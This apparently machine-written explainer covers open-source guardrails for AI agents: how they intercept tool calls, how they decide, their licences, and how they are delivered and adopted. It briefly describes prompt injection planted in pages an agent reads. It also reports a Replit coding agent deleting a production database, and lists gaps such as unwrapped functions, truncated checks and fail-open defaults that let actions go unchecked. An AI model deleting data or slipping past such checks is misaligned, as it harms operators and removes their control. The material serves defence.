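# Licensing and distribution of open-source guardrails for AI agents

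## AI agents, guardrails and open-source release

An open-source agent guardrail is a free program or model that checks what an AI agent is about to do and can stop it. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to do things such as run commands, send email, edit files or move money, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. Companies sell guardrails as cloud services and security products, but many developers, from large chip and software firms to individuals, also give them away. The free ones differ in how they make decisions, what their license terms are, and how much other software comes with them.

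Agents need a separate check partly because they can mistake text they read for instructions. An attacker can plant orders in a web page, email or document that the agent will read, which security researchers call prompt injection. Developers can train models to resist it, but *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which attackers who adapted to such defences still got past them. Agents also make damaging mistakes with no attacker present. The developers of *AvaKill*, a free firewall for agents, cite a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database. A guardrail is software outside the agent's own model that checks inputs, outputs or tool calls and allows, blocks, changes or escalates them, usually to a person.

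### From request to execution

If a customer tells an online shop's agent that a 900-dollar camera arrived broken, the shop's application passes the message to the agent's model, along with a list of the available tools and their arguments. The model produces structured text that names a tool, such as `refund_payment`, and sets the amount to 900. This text is a tool call, which is an agent's request to use a tool with specific arguments. The model cannot move money itself, so the application reads the call and runs the matching function, which sends an instruction to the shop's payment provider. The application then returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes the customer a reply.

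Ordinary software controls the step between the model's text and the running of a function, so a guardrail can intervene there. AgentGuard, which Luo and colleagues built at Fudan University, uses a small client inside the agent's program to catch each tool call and send it to a control server, along with the agent's identity, role, session and trust level. The server checks the call against the operator's policies and returns a decision, and the client then allows or refuses the call. Adding the client takes about ten lines of code. Policies can also refer to earlier events in the session. For example, a limit on single payments would miss nine refunds of 100 dollars each, but a policy that covers the session's history could catch them.

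Such a design needs a rule for what happens when the server crashes or the network drops. A guardrail fails open if it allows an action when the check breaks, and fails closed if it blocks the action. If a shop's refund guardrail fails closed, an outage blocks valid refunds as well as wrong ones.

The check can run inside the application, in a proxy on the network path, or in the operating system. *AvaKill* supports all three and controls them with one policy file. Inside the application, the guardrail can be a library that wraps the refund function, so that the function cannot run until the check has returned. It can also attach to a hook, a point where a program lets outside code run. *AvaKill* installs hooks in eight agents, including the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from NVIDIA, has "execution rails" that inspect a tool's inputs and outputs.

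A proxy is a separate program that traffic passes through. It can sit between the agent and its tools, where it would receive the refund request before the payment tool did. *AvaKill* is a proxy of this kind for tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. A proxy can also sit between the application and the model. With *Guardian Runtime*, a project on a personal GitHub account, the user changes one address in the agent's settings so that every prompt goes first to a program on the user's own machine. That program drops any prompt that contains, for instance, a password for a cloud account. Neither arrangement requires changes to the agent's code, so proxies suit closed products whose code the user cannot change.

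The operating system offers a lower level of control. Linux, macOS and Windows can each run a program in a sandbox, which restricts its access to files, processes, network connections and other resources. A sandbox could keep the shop's agent off the network, but it could not tell a 900-dollar refund from a 9-dollar one, because it does not work at the level of refunds.

Guardrails for AI agents do not yet have a standard form. Draft guidelines from AMTSO (2026), a body that sets standards for testing security software, cover several forms, including browser components and controls inside agent platforms. The guidelines list prompts, tool calls, an agent's writes to its own memory and messages between agents among the things a guardrail may inspect.

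### Three ways of deciding

A rule-based guardrail applies written rules, so the same input and state always give the same result. The small Python package *amanai* includes a sample rule that fits the camera case almost exactly. It requires approval when the tool `refund_payment` is called with an amount above 100, so if the agent requests 900, the function does not run until a person agrees. State is what the program stores between calls. For example, if a rule permits ten web searches a minute, the eleventh gets a different result from the tenth, even though the request is the same.

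A guard model is a trained model that classifies text or actions as allowed or not. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor. It reads a user's prompt or a model's response and generates the word "safe" or "unsafe", adding a code for the kind of harm if the text is unsafe. If a user asks how to make a bomb, it returns "unsafe" and S9, the code for indiscriminate weapons. One of its fourteen categories, code interpreter abuse, is meant for tool calls. The model learns to separate safe from unsafe text by training on a large number of examples that people have labeled. A shop that wanted a guard model for refunds would have to collect past requests, mark each as proper or improper, and train on the result.

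The third method gives a general model a written policy each time it makes a decision. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two such models and contrasted them with older classifiers, which are not given the policy their labellers followed and have to infer it from the labels. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take both a policy and the content to judge. The shop might write a policy that allows refunds above 100 dollars only after the warehouse has confirmed the return, and supply it along with the conversation that contains the tool call. The model writes out its reasoning and a conclusion, and the shop's code determines what to do with that conclusion. The shop can raise the limit to 200 dollars by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

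Many tools mix these methods. *LlamaFirewall*, Meta's framework for protecting agents, combines pattern rules with a small classifier that looks for prompt injection and a larger model that checks whether the agent's reasoning still serves the user's request. Luo and colleagues use rules, a model and human review. In the shop, a rule might approve refunds under 100 dollars, a model might review mid-sized ones, and a member of staff would review the camera refund.

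### What an open-source release involves

Suppose the shop's programmer writes code that checks refunds and wants to share it. She can publish the source code on a public site such as GitHub for others to read, but copyright law still reserves most copying and changing to her. A licence gives others permission to do these things. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows use, change and resale, including in closed products, under light conditions. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL or AGPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same terms. The AGPL also applies this requirement to modified versions that people use over a network.

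Few users want to copy files by hand, so she would also publish a package on a registry, a public service from which developers install code, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. One command then installs the package and its dependencies, the other code it needs. Dependencies are direct if the package names them and transitive if another dependency brings them in. Their number varies widely between packages. depscope's *agentguardx* page lists 13 for the small package agentguardx, though four entries are repeats and some are testing tools, and the package also has a mode that needs none. Dependencies can also make installation harder. NVIDIA's toolkit relies on a library partly written in C++, so users need a C++ compiler to install it.

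Package registries distribute code without guaranteeing that it is safe. Every package page on PyPI carries a note that the service does not audit packages. Attackers can therefore reach users through software they trust, for example with a malicious release of a real package. This kind of attack is called a supply-chain compromise.

Publishing a project also creates work for its maintainer, who has the right and the practical duty to fix, review and release its code. Users receive each correction as a new numbered version. If the maintainer loses interest, the owner may archive the project, making it read-only so that it accepts no fixes or reports. Anyone may then start a fork, a copy developed separately. Some owners instead seek income through open core, a business model with a free open-source base and paid additions.

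A guard model's code and its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, can carry different licences. The *LlamaFirewall* package on PyPI takes up 34 kilobytes, and several of its scanners need guard models that it downloads separately from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *LlamaFirewall* is part of PurpleLlama, Meta's wider set of safety tools. According to the project description on ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, Meta applies the MIT licence to PurpleLlama's evaluation code and its own Llama community licences to the guard models. Those community licences carry conditions that MIT lacks, and Meta asks for a full legal name and date of birth before it releases the Llama Guard 4 weights. OpenAI, by contrast, released the gpt-oss-safeguard weights under plain Apache 2.0. "Open" may therefore refer to a guardrail's code, its weights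 or both.

### The tools and their licences

Some of the best-known free tools began as filters for chatbots. Guardrails AI, a Python framework from the company of the same name, lets developers combine ready-made checks, such as one that tests whether text fits a pattern like a phone number and one that scores text for toxic language. LLM Guard, from the security company Protect AI, scans a model's inputs and outputs. Other tools were designed for agents from the start. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced seven packages. The central one checks every action against written rules before the action runs.

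Individuals have also published guardrails. *Agent Guardrail* allows each action, denies it, or holds it for approval. The *agent-guardrail* page on Socket, a company that scans packages for security problems, lists a single maintainer. The package agentguardx also has a single maintainer.

| Tool | Publisher | Kind | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | NVIDIA | Toolkit of rules and models | Apache 2.0 |
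| Guardrails AI | Guardrails AI | Framework for combining checks | Apache 2.0 |
| LLM Guard | Protect AI | Input and output scanners | MIT |
| PurpleLlama | Meta | Guard models and evaluation code | Llama community licences (models); MIT (evaluation code) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | Models that read a written policy | Apache 2.0 |
| Agent Governance Toolkit | Microsoft | Rule-based toolkit | MIT |
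| AgentGuard | Fudan University | Rules, model and human review | MIT |
| *AvaKill* | GitHub account "log-bell" | Rule-based firewall | AGPL 3.0 |
| *Guardian Runtime* | Personal GitHub account | Proxy and library | MIT |
| *Agent Guardrail* | Single maintainer | Rule-based library | MIT |
| agentguardx | Single maintainer | Tool-call checks | Apache 2.0 |

Some projects in the table may no longer be active or independent. LLM Guard's owner archived it in July 2026, and the legal-AI company Harvey announced in September that it was buying Guardrails AI.

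The Agent Security Index, a website that catalogues products for securing agents, listed 102 tools on 20 November 2026, of which 42 were open source. The list is one site's selection and is still marked "beta", though its editors check each entry against the vendor's own pages. It also includes many tools that aren't guardrails, such as services that attack agents to find their weaknesses and systems that manage agents' passwords. The narrower category *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* has 17 tools, 5 of them with an open-source edition. It omits gpt-oss-safeguard and all the one-person packages in the table, so it leaves out much of what people can download for free.

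### The case for the small permissive guardrail

The case for giving guardrails away is strongest for the smallest ones. The Python package *obex* checks tool calls and is released under the MIT licence. Its installable file is 14 kilobytes, and its core needs only Python's standard library. Its four types of rule block calls that contain a given pattern, block calls that lack a required pattern, look for personal data, and limit tools by the user's role. With one optional extra installed, operators can keep the rules in a plain settings file that compliance staff can review without reading Python. If a rule malfunctions, *obex* blocks the call. *amanai*, at 42 kilobytes, and *CallGuard* also need no other packages at run time.

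Anyone can use a guardrail released under a permissive open-source license without signing a contract or asking permission. A hospital or a student can run it, and a competing vendor can build it into a closed product and sell it. This matters for safety because the firms least likely to buy a security platform also deploy agents, and they can use a free guardrail on the same terms as everyone else.

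It also installs with one command. Developers don't need to download a model, rent a graphics processor or rely on an outside service to be running when the refund request arrives. Microsoft's engineers remarked that optional security "tends to go unadopted", and each extra installation step gives developers another reason to leave it out. Because it has no dependencies, they also don't have to keep another project's code up to date.

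Finally, one person can read the whole program. Python code that compresses to 14 kilobytes is probably one or two thousand lines, which a competent programmer can read in a day. She can trace the 900-dollar refund from the incoming call to the line that stops it, and write a test that fails if anyone removes that line. No one can read 12 billion parameters this way. If the author disappears, she already understands the program and has the legal right to continue it as a fork.

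## What the licences allow and require

The MIT licence, a text of 171 words, allows anyone to fork *obex* or sell it inside a closed product. *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016), a lawyer's commentary, describes the licence as a promise not to sue. A program's author controls who may copy and change it, and gives up most of that control under this licence to anyone who keeps its conditions. Apache 2.0, the other common choice for free guardrails, is many times longer, and much of the extra text deals with patents and notices.

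### MIT and Apache 2.0

Both the MIT License and Apache License 2.0 let a company change a guardrail and sell the result without publishing its changes. The standard MIT text in *MIT License*, from the licence-cataloguing project SPDX, gives anyone with a copy the right "to deal in the Software without restriction", including the rights to modify, sublicense and sell it. Under SPDX's *Apache License 2.0*, each contributor grants a worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence, and the company may set its own terms for whatever it adds. The MIT text contains neither "perpetual" nor "irrevocable", so a vendor that expects to ship a guardrail for ten years may prefer Apache's explicit wording. *Licence Profile*, a law-journal article on Apache 2.0, finds the Apache copyright grant far less ambiguous under US law than that of the older BSD licence.

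The MIT licence requires only that every copy or substantial portion of the software include the copyright notice and the licence text. Vendors usually meet this condition with a page of third-party licences in their products. A company that runs the guardrail only on its own servers does not distribute copies, so it does not have to provide the notice. Under Apache 2.0, anyone who passes on the code must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices in the source. If the project has a NOTICE file, its attributions must also appear somewhere in the product.

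The two licences differ most on patents. A patent covers a method, so a company can infringe one even by using code it has permission to copy. Suppose a payments firm holds a patent on a technique for spotting split refunds and contributes that technique to a free guardrail. If the guardrail is under MIT, a vendor that ships it would have to argue that permission to "use" and "deal in" the software included the patent. *The MIT License, Line by Line* treats that argument as possible but weak, because most of the licence's wording relates to copyright.

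Apache 2.0 removes this doubt by having each contributor license the patent claims that its contribution necessarily infringes, alone or in combination with the project. The vendor can therefore ship the guardrail as published without infringing the payments firm's patent. The licence does not cover patents held by non-contributors, or claims that only the vendor's own additions infringe.

Under Apache 2.0, a company loses its patent licences for a project if it sues anyone claiming that the project infringes a patent. The patent licences end on the day it files the suit, but its copyright licence continues. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is under Apache 2.0, so a firm that built the toolkit into a product and then sued a rival, claiming that the toolkit infringed its patent, would lose its licence to any NVIDIA patents that cover the toolkit. A start-up without patents gives up nothing under this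 clause, and it gains some protection because other users have a reason not to sue.

Apache 2.0 does not grant permission to use the project's trade names, except to describe where the code came from. The MIT licence does not mention names, but its permission to copy the code does not cover the project's name. A company that sells a modified version of NeMo Guardrails should therefore sell it under a different name.

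A less obvious difference between the licences is how they treat patches from outsiders. Apache 2.0 covers anything a contributor deliberately submits to the project, unless they state otherwise. The MIT licence has no such rule, and contributors keep the copyright in their own additions. GitHub later added a similar default to its terms of service for code on its site. A vendor's lawyers may still want to know who wrote which parts of a small MIT project before the vendor buys or embeds it.

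### Copyleft and source-available terms

A company that sells a modified GPL guardrail must keep it under the GPL and offer customers the source code. Whether this duty extends to the rest of the product depends on how the guardrail is connected to it. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) notes that other software inherits the GPL only if it forms a single work with the GPL code. A vendor that imports a GPL guardrail as a library might therefore have to publish the source of its whole agent. If the guardrail runs as a separate proxy, the licence probably doesn't cover the agent, though lawyers disagree about where a single work ends.

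*AvaKill*'s licence, the AGPL, extends this duty to anyone who lets people interact with a modified version over a network. This wording fits web applications better than guardrails. When a customer asks a shop's agent for a refund, she exchanges messages only with the agent, while the firewall checks tool calls in the background. It is unclear whether she "interacts" with the firewall, so a cautious company would assume she does.

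Version 3 of the GPL and the AGPL contain the same patent grant. Each contributor licenses its essential patent claims to anyone who runs, changes or passes on its version of the software. A product manual on ManualsLib reprints the GPL's clause.

Source-available licences let people read the code but restrict what they do with it. Under the Business Source License, for example, anyone may copy, change and test a program, but production use needs the owner's permission. Each version switches to an open-source licence after four years at most. A hospital could inspect and test such a guardrail, but might have to pay before using it to protect a working agent.

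| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | AGPL 3.0 | Business Source License 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed resale of a modified version | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed before the switch, unless the owner agrees |
| What goes with each copy | Licence text, copyright notice | Licence text, notices, marks on changed files | Licence text, notices, marks on changes, full source | Licence text |
| Patents | Unclear | Express grant, which ends if the user sues over the project | Express grant; a patent suit over the program breaches the licence | No express grant |
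| Trade names | Not mentioned | Withheld | Author may withhold them | Withheld |

### The dispute over closed improvements

Critics of permissive licences object that a vendor can take a free guardrail, improve it privately and sell the better version. This could leave users of the free version exposed, because a vendor that discovers a prompt injection that gets past one of the rules can fix its paid product without disclosing the flaw.

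Developers can train a new model from one licensed under Apache 2.0 and release it under stricter terms. Superagent, a security company, did this with Qwen3, a family of language models that Alibaba released under Apache 2.0. It used them to train three small guard models, which return a pass or block decision, and released these under CC BY-NC 4.0, which allows only non-commercial use. Researchers can use the guard models for free, but businesses must buy a separate licence, even though the base model cost Superagent nothing.

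Copyleft would only partly prevent companies from keeping their changes to a guardrail private. A company that modifies a GPL-licensed guardrail for its own staff and never distributes it can keep every change secret. New attack patterns may also be stored in a separate rules file that the program's licence does not cover.

Defenders of permissive terms reply that many companies will not use copyleft code, so a copyleft guardrail protects fewer agents. Google, for example, forbids its engineers to use AGPL software. Developers mostly choose permissive terms for their own work too. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 90.6% of the licences in GitHub projects that use AI models were permissive and 6.3% were copyleft. This suggests that a copyleft guardrail would be unusual among the projects it is meant for, but it doesn't show how many companies have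 turned down a guardrail because of its licence.

The argument for permissive licences is strongest for the smallest tools. If a company dislikes the licence terms of a thousand-line Python tool, it can write its own version in a few weeks, and the original project gains neither a user nor any improvements. Copyleft is more useful for a large guardrail that would be expensive to rebuild.

### Bans on harmful uses

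If a safety tool's licence forbids harmful uses, the tool is not open source by the usual definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains. The definition's fifth clause prohibits discrimination against any person or group, and its sixth prohibits limits on the field in which people use the program. Neither has an exception for harmful uses. The main purpose of the sixth clause was to stop licences from excluding commercial users, but it also rules out a ban on weapons work.

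Bans on certain uses also create uncertainty for honest users. The JSON licence, a variant of MIT, adds the sentence "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." A debt collector that wanted to put a guardrail under this licence on its agent could not tell from that sentence whether it had permission.

Supporters of bans on certain uses argue that publishers of powerful software should keep some say over what people do with it. Responsible AI Licenses put this into practice. They aim to prevent harmful uses while still allowing free sharing for authorised purposes, according to *Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL)*, an explainer from the security company Mend.io. The argument applies to guardrails because a filter can also be used for censorship. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard judges text against whatever policy its user writes, so an employer could use it to flag every message about forming a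 union. If the licence banned surveillance, the publisher could sue for infringement, and some companies' lawyers would stop the project before it began.

A ban on certain uses has little effect on people who ignore licences, and it can prohibit uses that the publisher would welcome. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits uses that risk death or injury, including the operation of critical infrastructure and heavy machinery. A power company might want Llama Guard to check an agent's commands before they reach its equipment. The policy makes no exception for safety checks, so the company would need advice from a lawyer or Meta before installing Llama Guard. Bans make more sense for a model that can do harm on its own than for a small program that compares tool calls with a list of rules.

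### Terms on guard-model weights

Meta licenses Llama Guard 4 at no charge and allows people to use, change and redistribute the model, subject to conditions. Some of these would surprise a developer who is used to the MIT licence.

A company needs a separate licence, which Meta may refuse, if its products had more than 700 million users in the calendar month before Llama 4's release in April 2025. A company that grows past the threshold after that month keeps its rights. Meta introduced the rule with Llama 2, and Fortune (2023) read it as a move to lock out rivals. The rule affects very few firms and does not apply to a company that receives the model inside a finished product from someone else.

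The attribution terms apply more widely. Anyone who offers a product or service that contains the model must display "Built with Llama", for example on a website or in the documentation. Anyone who distributes the model must also supply a copy of the agreement and a notice with set wording. CrowdStrike's *Legal Notices* for one of its AI-security products include the "Built with Llama" line and the full Llama 3.1 licence.

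The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs. If a shop uses Llama Guard to label customer messages, trains its own classifier on those labels and publishes it, the classifier's name must begin with "Llama", even though it contains none of Meta's weights.

Users must also follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which is part of the agreement. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. A user that sues anyone over a claim that Llama infringes the user's intellectual property loses the entire licence, whereas under Apache 2.0 it would lose only the patent licence.

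The policy withholds the main rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies based in the European Union and people who live there. It does not name Llama Guard 4, but that model is multimodal and carries the same licence. *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, Microsoft's catalogue page for an earlier guard model, repeats the exclusion for multimodal models of the Llama 3.2 generation. A company based in the EU should probably assume that it may not install Llama Guard 4 itself, though it may use a finished product that contains the model. The exclusion does not apply to the text-only versions of Llama Guard 3.

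OpenAI's terms for gpt-oss-safeguard are much simpler. The weights are under Apache 2.0, which includes a patent grant and sets no limit on the size of the user. A separate usage policy of a few lines requires users to follow applicable law, which they must already do. A vendor can train a commercial guardrail from these weights and give it any name that does not use OpenAI's trademarks.

The licences of other guard models have to be checked one at a time. IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026), a consultancy's comparison from September, found that several vendors had released models from the same family on the same day, one under permissive terms and another under restrictive terms. Secondary sources on the same model can also conflict. A copy of Meta's project description from early 2025 on ecosyste.ms lists Llama Guard 3-8B under the Llama 3.2 licence, while Mozilla.ai's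 documentation page *Llama Guard* lists it under Llama 3.1. The host can add conditions too. On NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page, developers who try the model on NVIDIA's servers accept NVIDIA's trial terms and model licence along with Meta's.

The word "open" on a product page is therefore a poor guide to a model's licence terms. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* calls Llama Guard 3 "an open-source model", but the model's licence has the same user threshold and a use policy, both of which conflict with the Open Source Definition. The European Open Source AI Index (2025), an academic catalogue, lists the Llama 4 licence as not recognised by the Open Source Initiative.

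### An MIT package with Llama weights

Suppose the shop's programmer publishes her refund checker on PyPI as `refundcheck`, under the MIT licence. The package contains a few hundred lines of Python. It downloads Llama Guard 4 from Hugging Face on its first run and uses the model to screen customers' messages. A travel agency in Chicago sees "MIT" on the PyPI page and installs the package.

The agency now has two licences from two owners. The programmer's licence covers the Python code, which the agency may change and sell as long as it keeps her notice. Meta's licence covers the weights, and the agency accepts it by clicking a button on Hugging Face or by using the model. The programmer's MIT label is accurate for the code she wrote, but she could not have put the weights under MIT because she doesn't own them and Meta gave her no right to replace its terms.

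If the agency puts the checker behind its public booking agent, it has to display "Built with Llama" and follow Meta's use policy. If it sells the checker to other travel firms with the weights included, it must also pass on Meta's agreement and notice. It can avoid these duties by deleting the model and keeping the Python rules, which need only the MIT licence. An agency in Lisbon could use the Python code on the same terms as the one in Chicago, but probably has no right to run the model.

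Chennabasappa and Nikolaidis, two of the developers of Meta's LlamaFirewall, describe the framework as open source, but the guard models it downloads come under Meta's Llama licences. The scanner that checks the agent's reasoning also requires an account with Together, a company that runs models as a service and has its own terms. CodeShield, the scanner that looks for insecure code, has an MIT licence and uses no guard model. A company's obligations therefore depend on which scanners it turns on.

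### Two audits of licences in practice

Researchers at Queen's University in Canada have run two large audits of what happens to licences when AI models are built into software. In the 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face. They took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned them. They then parsed each file and kept only those with code that loads a model, which left 136,375 projects. Finally, they identified the projects' licences with a scanning tool and used a table of rules to determine whether each was compatible with the model's licence.

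Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 128,568 (35.5%) broke licence terms, nearly always because a project with a permissive licence used a model with restrictions. Model-specific licences such as Meta's accounted for 84.9% of these conflicts.

That figure is hard to interpret. In the case of `refundcheck`, its author did nothing wrong by putting her own code under MIT and leaving the weights under Meta's terms, but a comparison of licence categories would probably count her package as a violation. The researchers note that model licences commonly let an application's code have a different licence, as long as the original terms accompany the model. The rate also depends heavily on the rules used, and fell from 35.5% to 3.2% when the team applied the European Commission's compatibility table, which has no rules for model-specific licences. The audit shows that restrictions on a model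 rarely appear in the licence of the software that uses it, but how many developers breach those restrictions remains uncertain.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models and applications labelled with a permissive licence included the licence text. The researchers traced chains from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that used the model, and kept those in which all three were labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. They found at least 90% of the licence's wording in the files of 171 of 4,077 models (4.2%) and 15,081 of 16,408 applications (91.9%).

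Hugging Face's design explains much of this gap. Publishers there usually record the licence as a label on the model's page, while GitHub projects usually include a licence file. The researchers argue that without the licence text, a user may have no valid permission and could face a lawsuit. That risk seems small in most cases, since a publisher who labelled a model "Apache 2.0" would struggle to convince a court that she hadn't meant to license it. The practical problem is that a vendor can't pass on a notice it never received. Even when a model included its licence and a copyright notice, only 121 of 2,104 links to applications (5.75%) kept the notice.

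Neither audit reports separate results for guardrails. The 2026 sample excludes Llama Guard, because Meta's licence is not permissive, and covers only models whose publishers named their training data, which few do. Both audits start from AI models, so a rule-based package such as *obex* would not appear in either. Package registries are a better comparison for small guardrails. Wu and colleagues, cited by Jewitt and colleagues, found incomplete licence information in 13.43% of packages on PyPI and 7.3% on npm. Most small guardrails therefore probably have complete licence information, and a developer can check any of them in a minute by opening its licence file.

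### Code written mostly by AI

All of these licences depend on someone owning the copyright in the code, but a guardrail that a coding agent wrote may have no copyright owner. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded, in the second part of its report on copyright and artificial intelligence, that copyright protects only what a human author contributes. It found that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the output to be its author, though the person can own their edits to the output and a creative selection or arrangement of it. In March 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that US copyright law requires a human author.

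Suppose the shop's programmer asks an agent for a rule engine, accepts its 1,500 lines unchanged and writes another 200 lines of refund rules herself. She owns the copyright in her 200 lines, and perhaps in the way she arranged the whole, but probably nobody owns the copyright in the other 1,500. If so, people don't need the permission her MIT licence gives them for most of the package, and a vendor could remove her name from the engine without infringing anything.

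If nobody owns the copyright in a guardrail engine, a permissive licence loses little, because its author meant to let people copy the code anyway. A copyleft licence loses more, because only the threat of a copyright suit makes vendors comply with it. Without that threat, a vendor can improve the engine and sell the result as closed source, whatever the licence terms. Apache's patent grant keeps some value, because patents do not depend on copyright.

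An author must normally register the copyright before enforcing a licence in the United States. The Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose any AI-generated material beyond a trivial amount and to claim only the human part. Few projects record which lines a person wrote, so users seldom have that information. A company that embeds a guardrail lacking such a record would do best to keep the notice in place, which is far easier than proving that a machine wrote the code.

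## How guardrails are delivered and who adopts them

A licence lets a company use a guardrail, but the guardrail protects an agent only if the agent's actions pass through it. Whether they do depends largely on the form in which people install the guardrail.

### Five forms of delivery

A library checks only the functions that a developer has wrapped. With *Agent Guardrail*, the one-person Python package, the developer writes `@guardrail` above a function, and Python runs the check whenever the program calls that function. If the shop's programmer marks `refund_payment` this way and a colleague later adds `issue_store_credit` without the mark, the agent can issue 900 dollars in credit without a check.

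The package's sample wrapper can fail to stop even a marked function. It passes only the first 200 characters of the function's first argument to the rules, so the end of a long command goes unchecked. It also stops the function only when the decision is "deny". If the decision is "require approval", the function appears to run anyway, unless the developer adds code that waits for a person to approve it.

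A proxy is easier to manage across many agents because one team can run it and update the rules for all of them at once. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source proxy from the security company Tuskira that checks every MCP tool call against a profile. The proxy can't detect shell commands that an agent runs directly. But it keeps passwords and keys out of the agents' settings, so an agent can't easily bypass it to reach a service that requires a key, such as a payment service.

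Some guardrails run as separate programs, as proxies do, but depend on the developer as much as a library does. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit can run as a "sidecar", a program that runs alongside the agent. Microsoft's *Integration Tiers* warns that the sidecar does not intercept tool calls automatically. The application has to request a decision from it before each call, and a developer can forget to write the code for that request.

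Desktop programs protect agents on one person's computer. HOL Guard pauses risky commands from the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and Codex (Pogorelec, 2026, *HOL Guard*). The security vendor Bitdefender offers a free Mac program, AI Guardian (Udinmwen, October 2026, *AI agents can now face an explicit security verdict before acting*). Neither program would protect the shop's refund agent if that agent ran on a server.

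Many desktop guardrails also need the agent's maker to provide a hook. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) compared six coding tools in June and listed hooks that can block an action for only two, Cursor and Claude Code. HOL Guard covered Codex by August, so such lists go out of date quickly.

Downloadable weights give the user a model that nobody else can change or switch off. The model only classifies text, so other code must send it each tool call and act on the result. Model sizes vary. AgentGuard for .NET, a library for Microsoft's .NET platform, comes with a 22-megabyte model that takes about 8 milliseconds per check. Inter-Agent Guard's model is about 164 megabytes, and its *Quick start* has users download it separately. If they skip that step, the program runs its rules without the model and reports an error only if the developer has chosen to require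 the model.

Guard models may also be weak on the actions that matter most for agents. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* notes that developers train most of them on an agent system's inputs and outputs, not on the tool calls and messages inside it.

With a hosted service, the user needs little more than an account key, and the provider runs the check on its own servers. The provider can improve detection for every customer at once, but it can also raise the price or close the service. If the network fails, a setting that users may never have checked determines whether unchecked content is allowed through (failing open) or blocked (failing closed). In AgentGuard for .NET, checks by a remote classifier or a large language model fail open by default, while the local models fail closed.

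| Form | What the user installs | Who runs it | Who can update it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | A package inside the agent's program | The agent's developer | The developer, by installing a new version | Calls that nobody wrapped |
| Proxy | A separate program, plus a changed address | Usually a central team | That team, for all agents at once | Traffic that takes another route |
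| Desktop program | An application on a personal computer | The employee or IT department | The publisher, through new releases | Agents on servers, and agents it doesn't support |
| Downloadable weights | A model file and code to run it | The company, on its own hardware | The company, by downloading a new model | Text that nobody sends to the model, and unfamiliar attacks |
| Hosted service | An account key and a small client | The provider | The provider, at any time | Calls that nobody sends, and calls during an outage if it fails open |

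Companies can combine these forms. *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* (Posta, 2026) demonstrates a setup in which the open-source proxy agentgateway intercepts MCP calls and requests a decision from Microsoft's toolkit, so the company doesn't have to put the toolkit inside each agent.

### An adoption decision inside a company

Suppose a retail chain wants a guardrail for its refund agent, and its developers propose a small MIT-licensed library with no dependencies. Legal review is likely to be short, because most companies' lawyers already know the licence. The licence helps much less if the library sends customers' messages to a hosted service. The lawyers then have to review the provider's contract and its handling of personal data, which the MIT licence does not cover.

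A short dependency list also makes security review easier, since reviewers have one package to read and one publisher to investigate. They still need to find out whether the guardrail stops bad refunds, starting with its defaults. *Agent Guardrail* allows any call that matches none of its rules, so a new payment tool would be unrestricted until somebody wrote a rule for it.

The installation method also merits review. GoPlus Labs' *Runtime Security for AI Agents* tells users to install its guardrail with a command that downloads a script and runs it immediately. To test the guardrail, GoPlus Labs suggests asking the agent to run the same kind of command, which the guardrail should treat as high-risk and either block or hold for approval.

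Integration usually takes longer than either review. The developers have to find every route by which the agent can move money, and the guardrail has to work in their programming language. A Python library is little use to a team that writes in C#. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them current. The consultancy Rubinlake notes in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, its assessment of Microsoft's toolkit, that changing a rule requires editing a file, running tests and deploying software, so legal and compliance staff depend on engineers. Rubinlake expects most teams to have difficulty deciding who owns the rules.

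A free guardrail has running costs too. *Agent Guardrail* includes an optional paid service that charges 0.6 cents per check at its cheapest rate, or 60 dollars for 10,000 checks. A company that runs the server itself can leave billing off. Staff time is likely to cost more. If the chain's agent handles 10,000 refunds a day and sends 2% of them to a person for three minutes each, the approvals take ten hours of work a day.

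A permissive licence and a short dependency list therefore save time mainly in the first two stages. They make a guardrail easy to try, but most of the work of using one is in integration, rules and approvals.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released its toolkit under the MIT licence on 2 April 2026, as seven packages that developers can install separately. A company can start with the rule engine and add the identity package once its agents start messaging each other. Another package can shut down a runaway agent, and another collects evidence for compliance reviews.

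Microsoft's toolkit attaches to agent frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build agents. It uses hooks that most frameworks already provide, such as LangChain's callbacks or the plugin system in Google's Agent Development Kit, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents. Developers are also less likely to leave a tool unchecked because they forgot to wrap it, since the framework can trigger the check for each tool. The check still doesn't cover tools that the agent reaches outside the framework.

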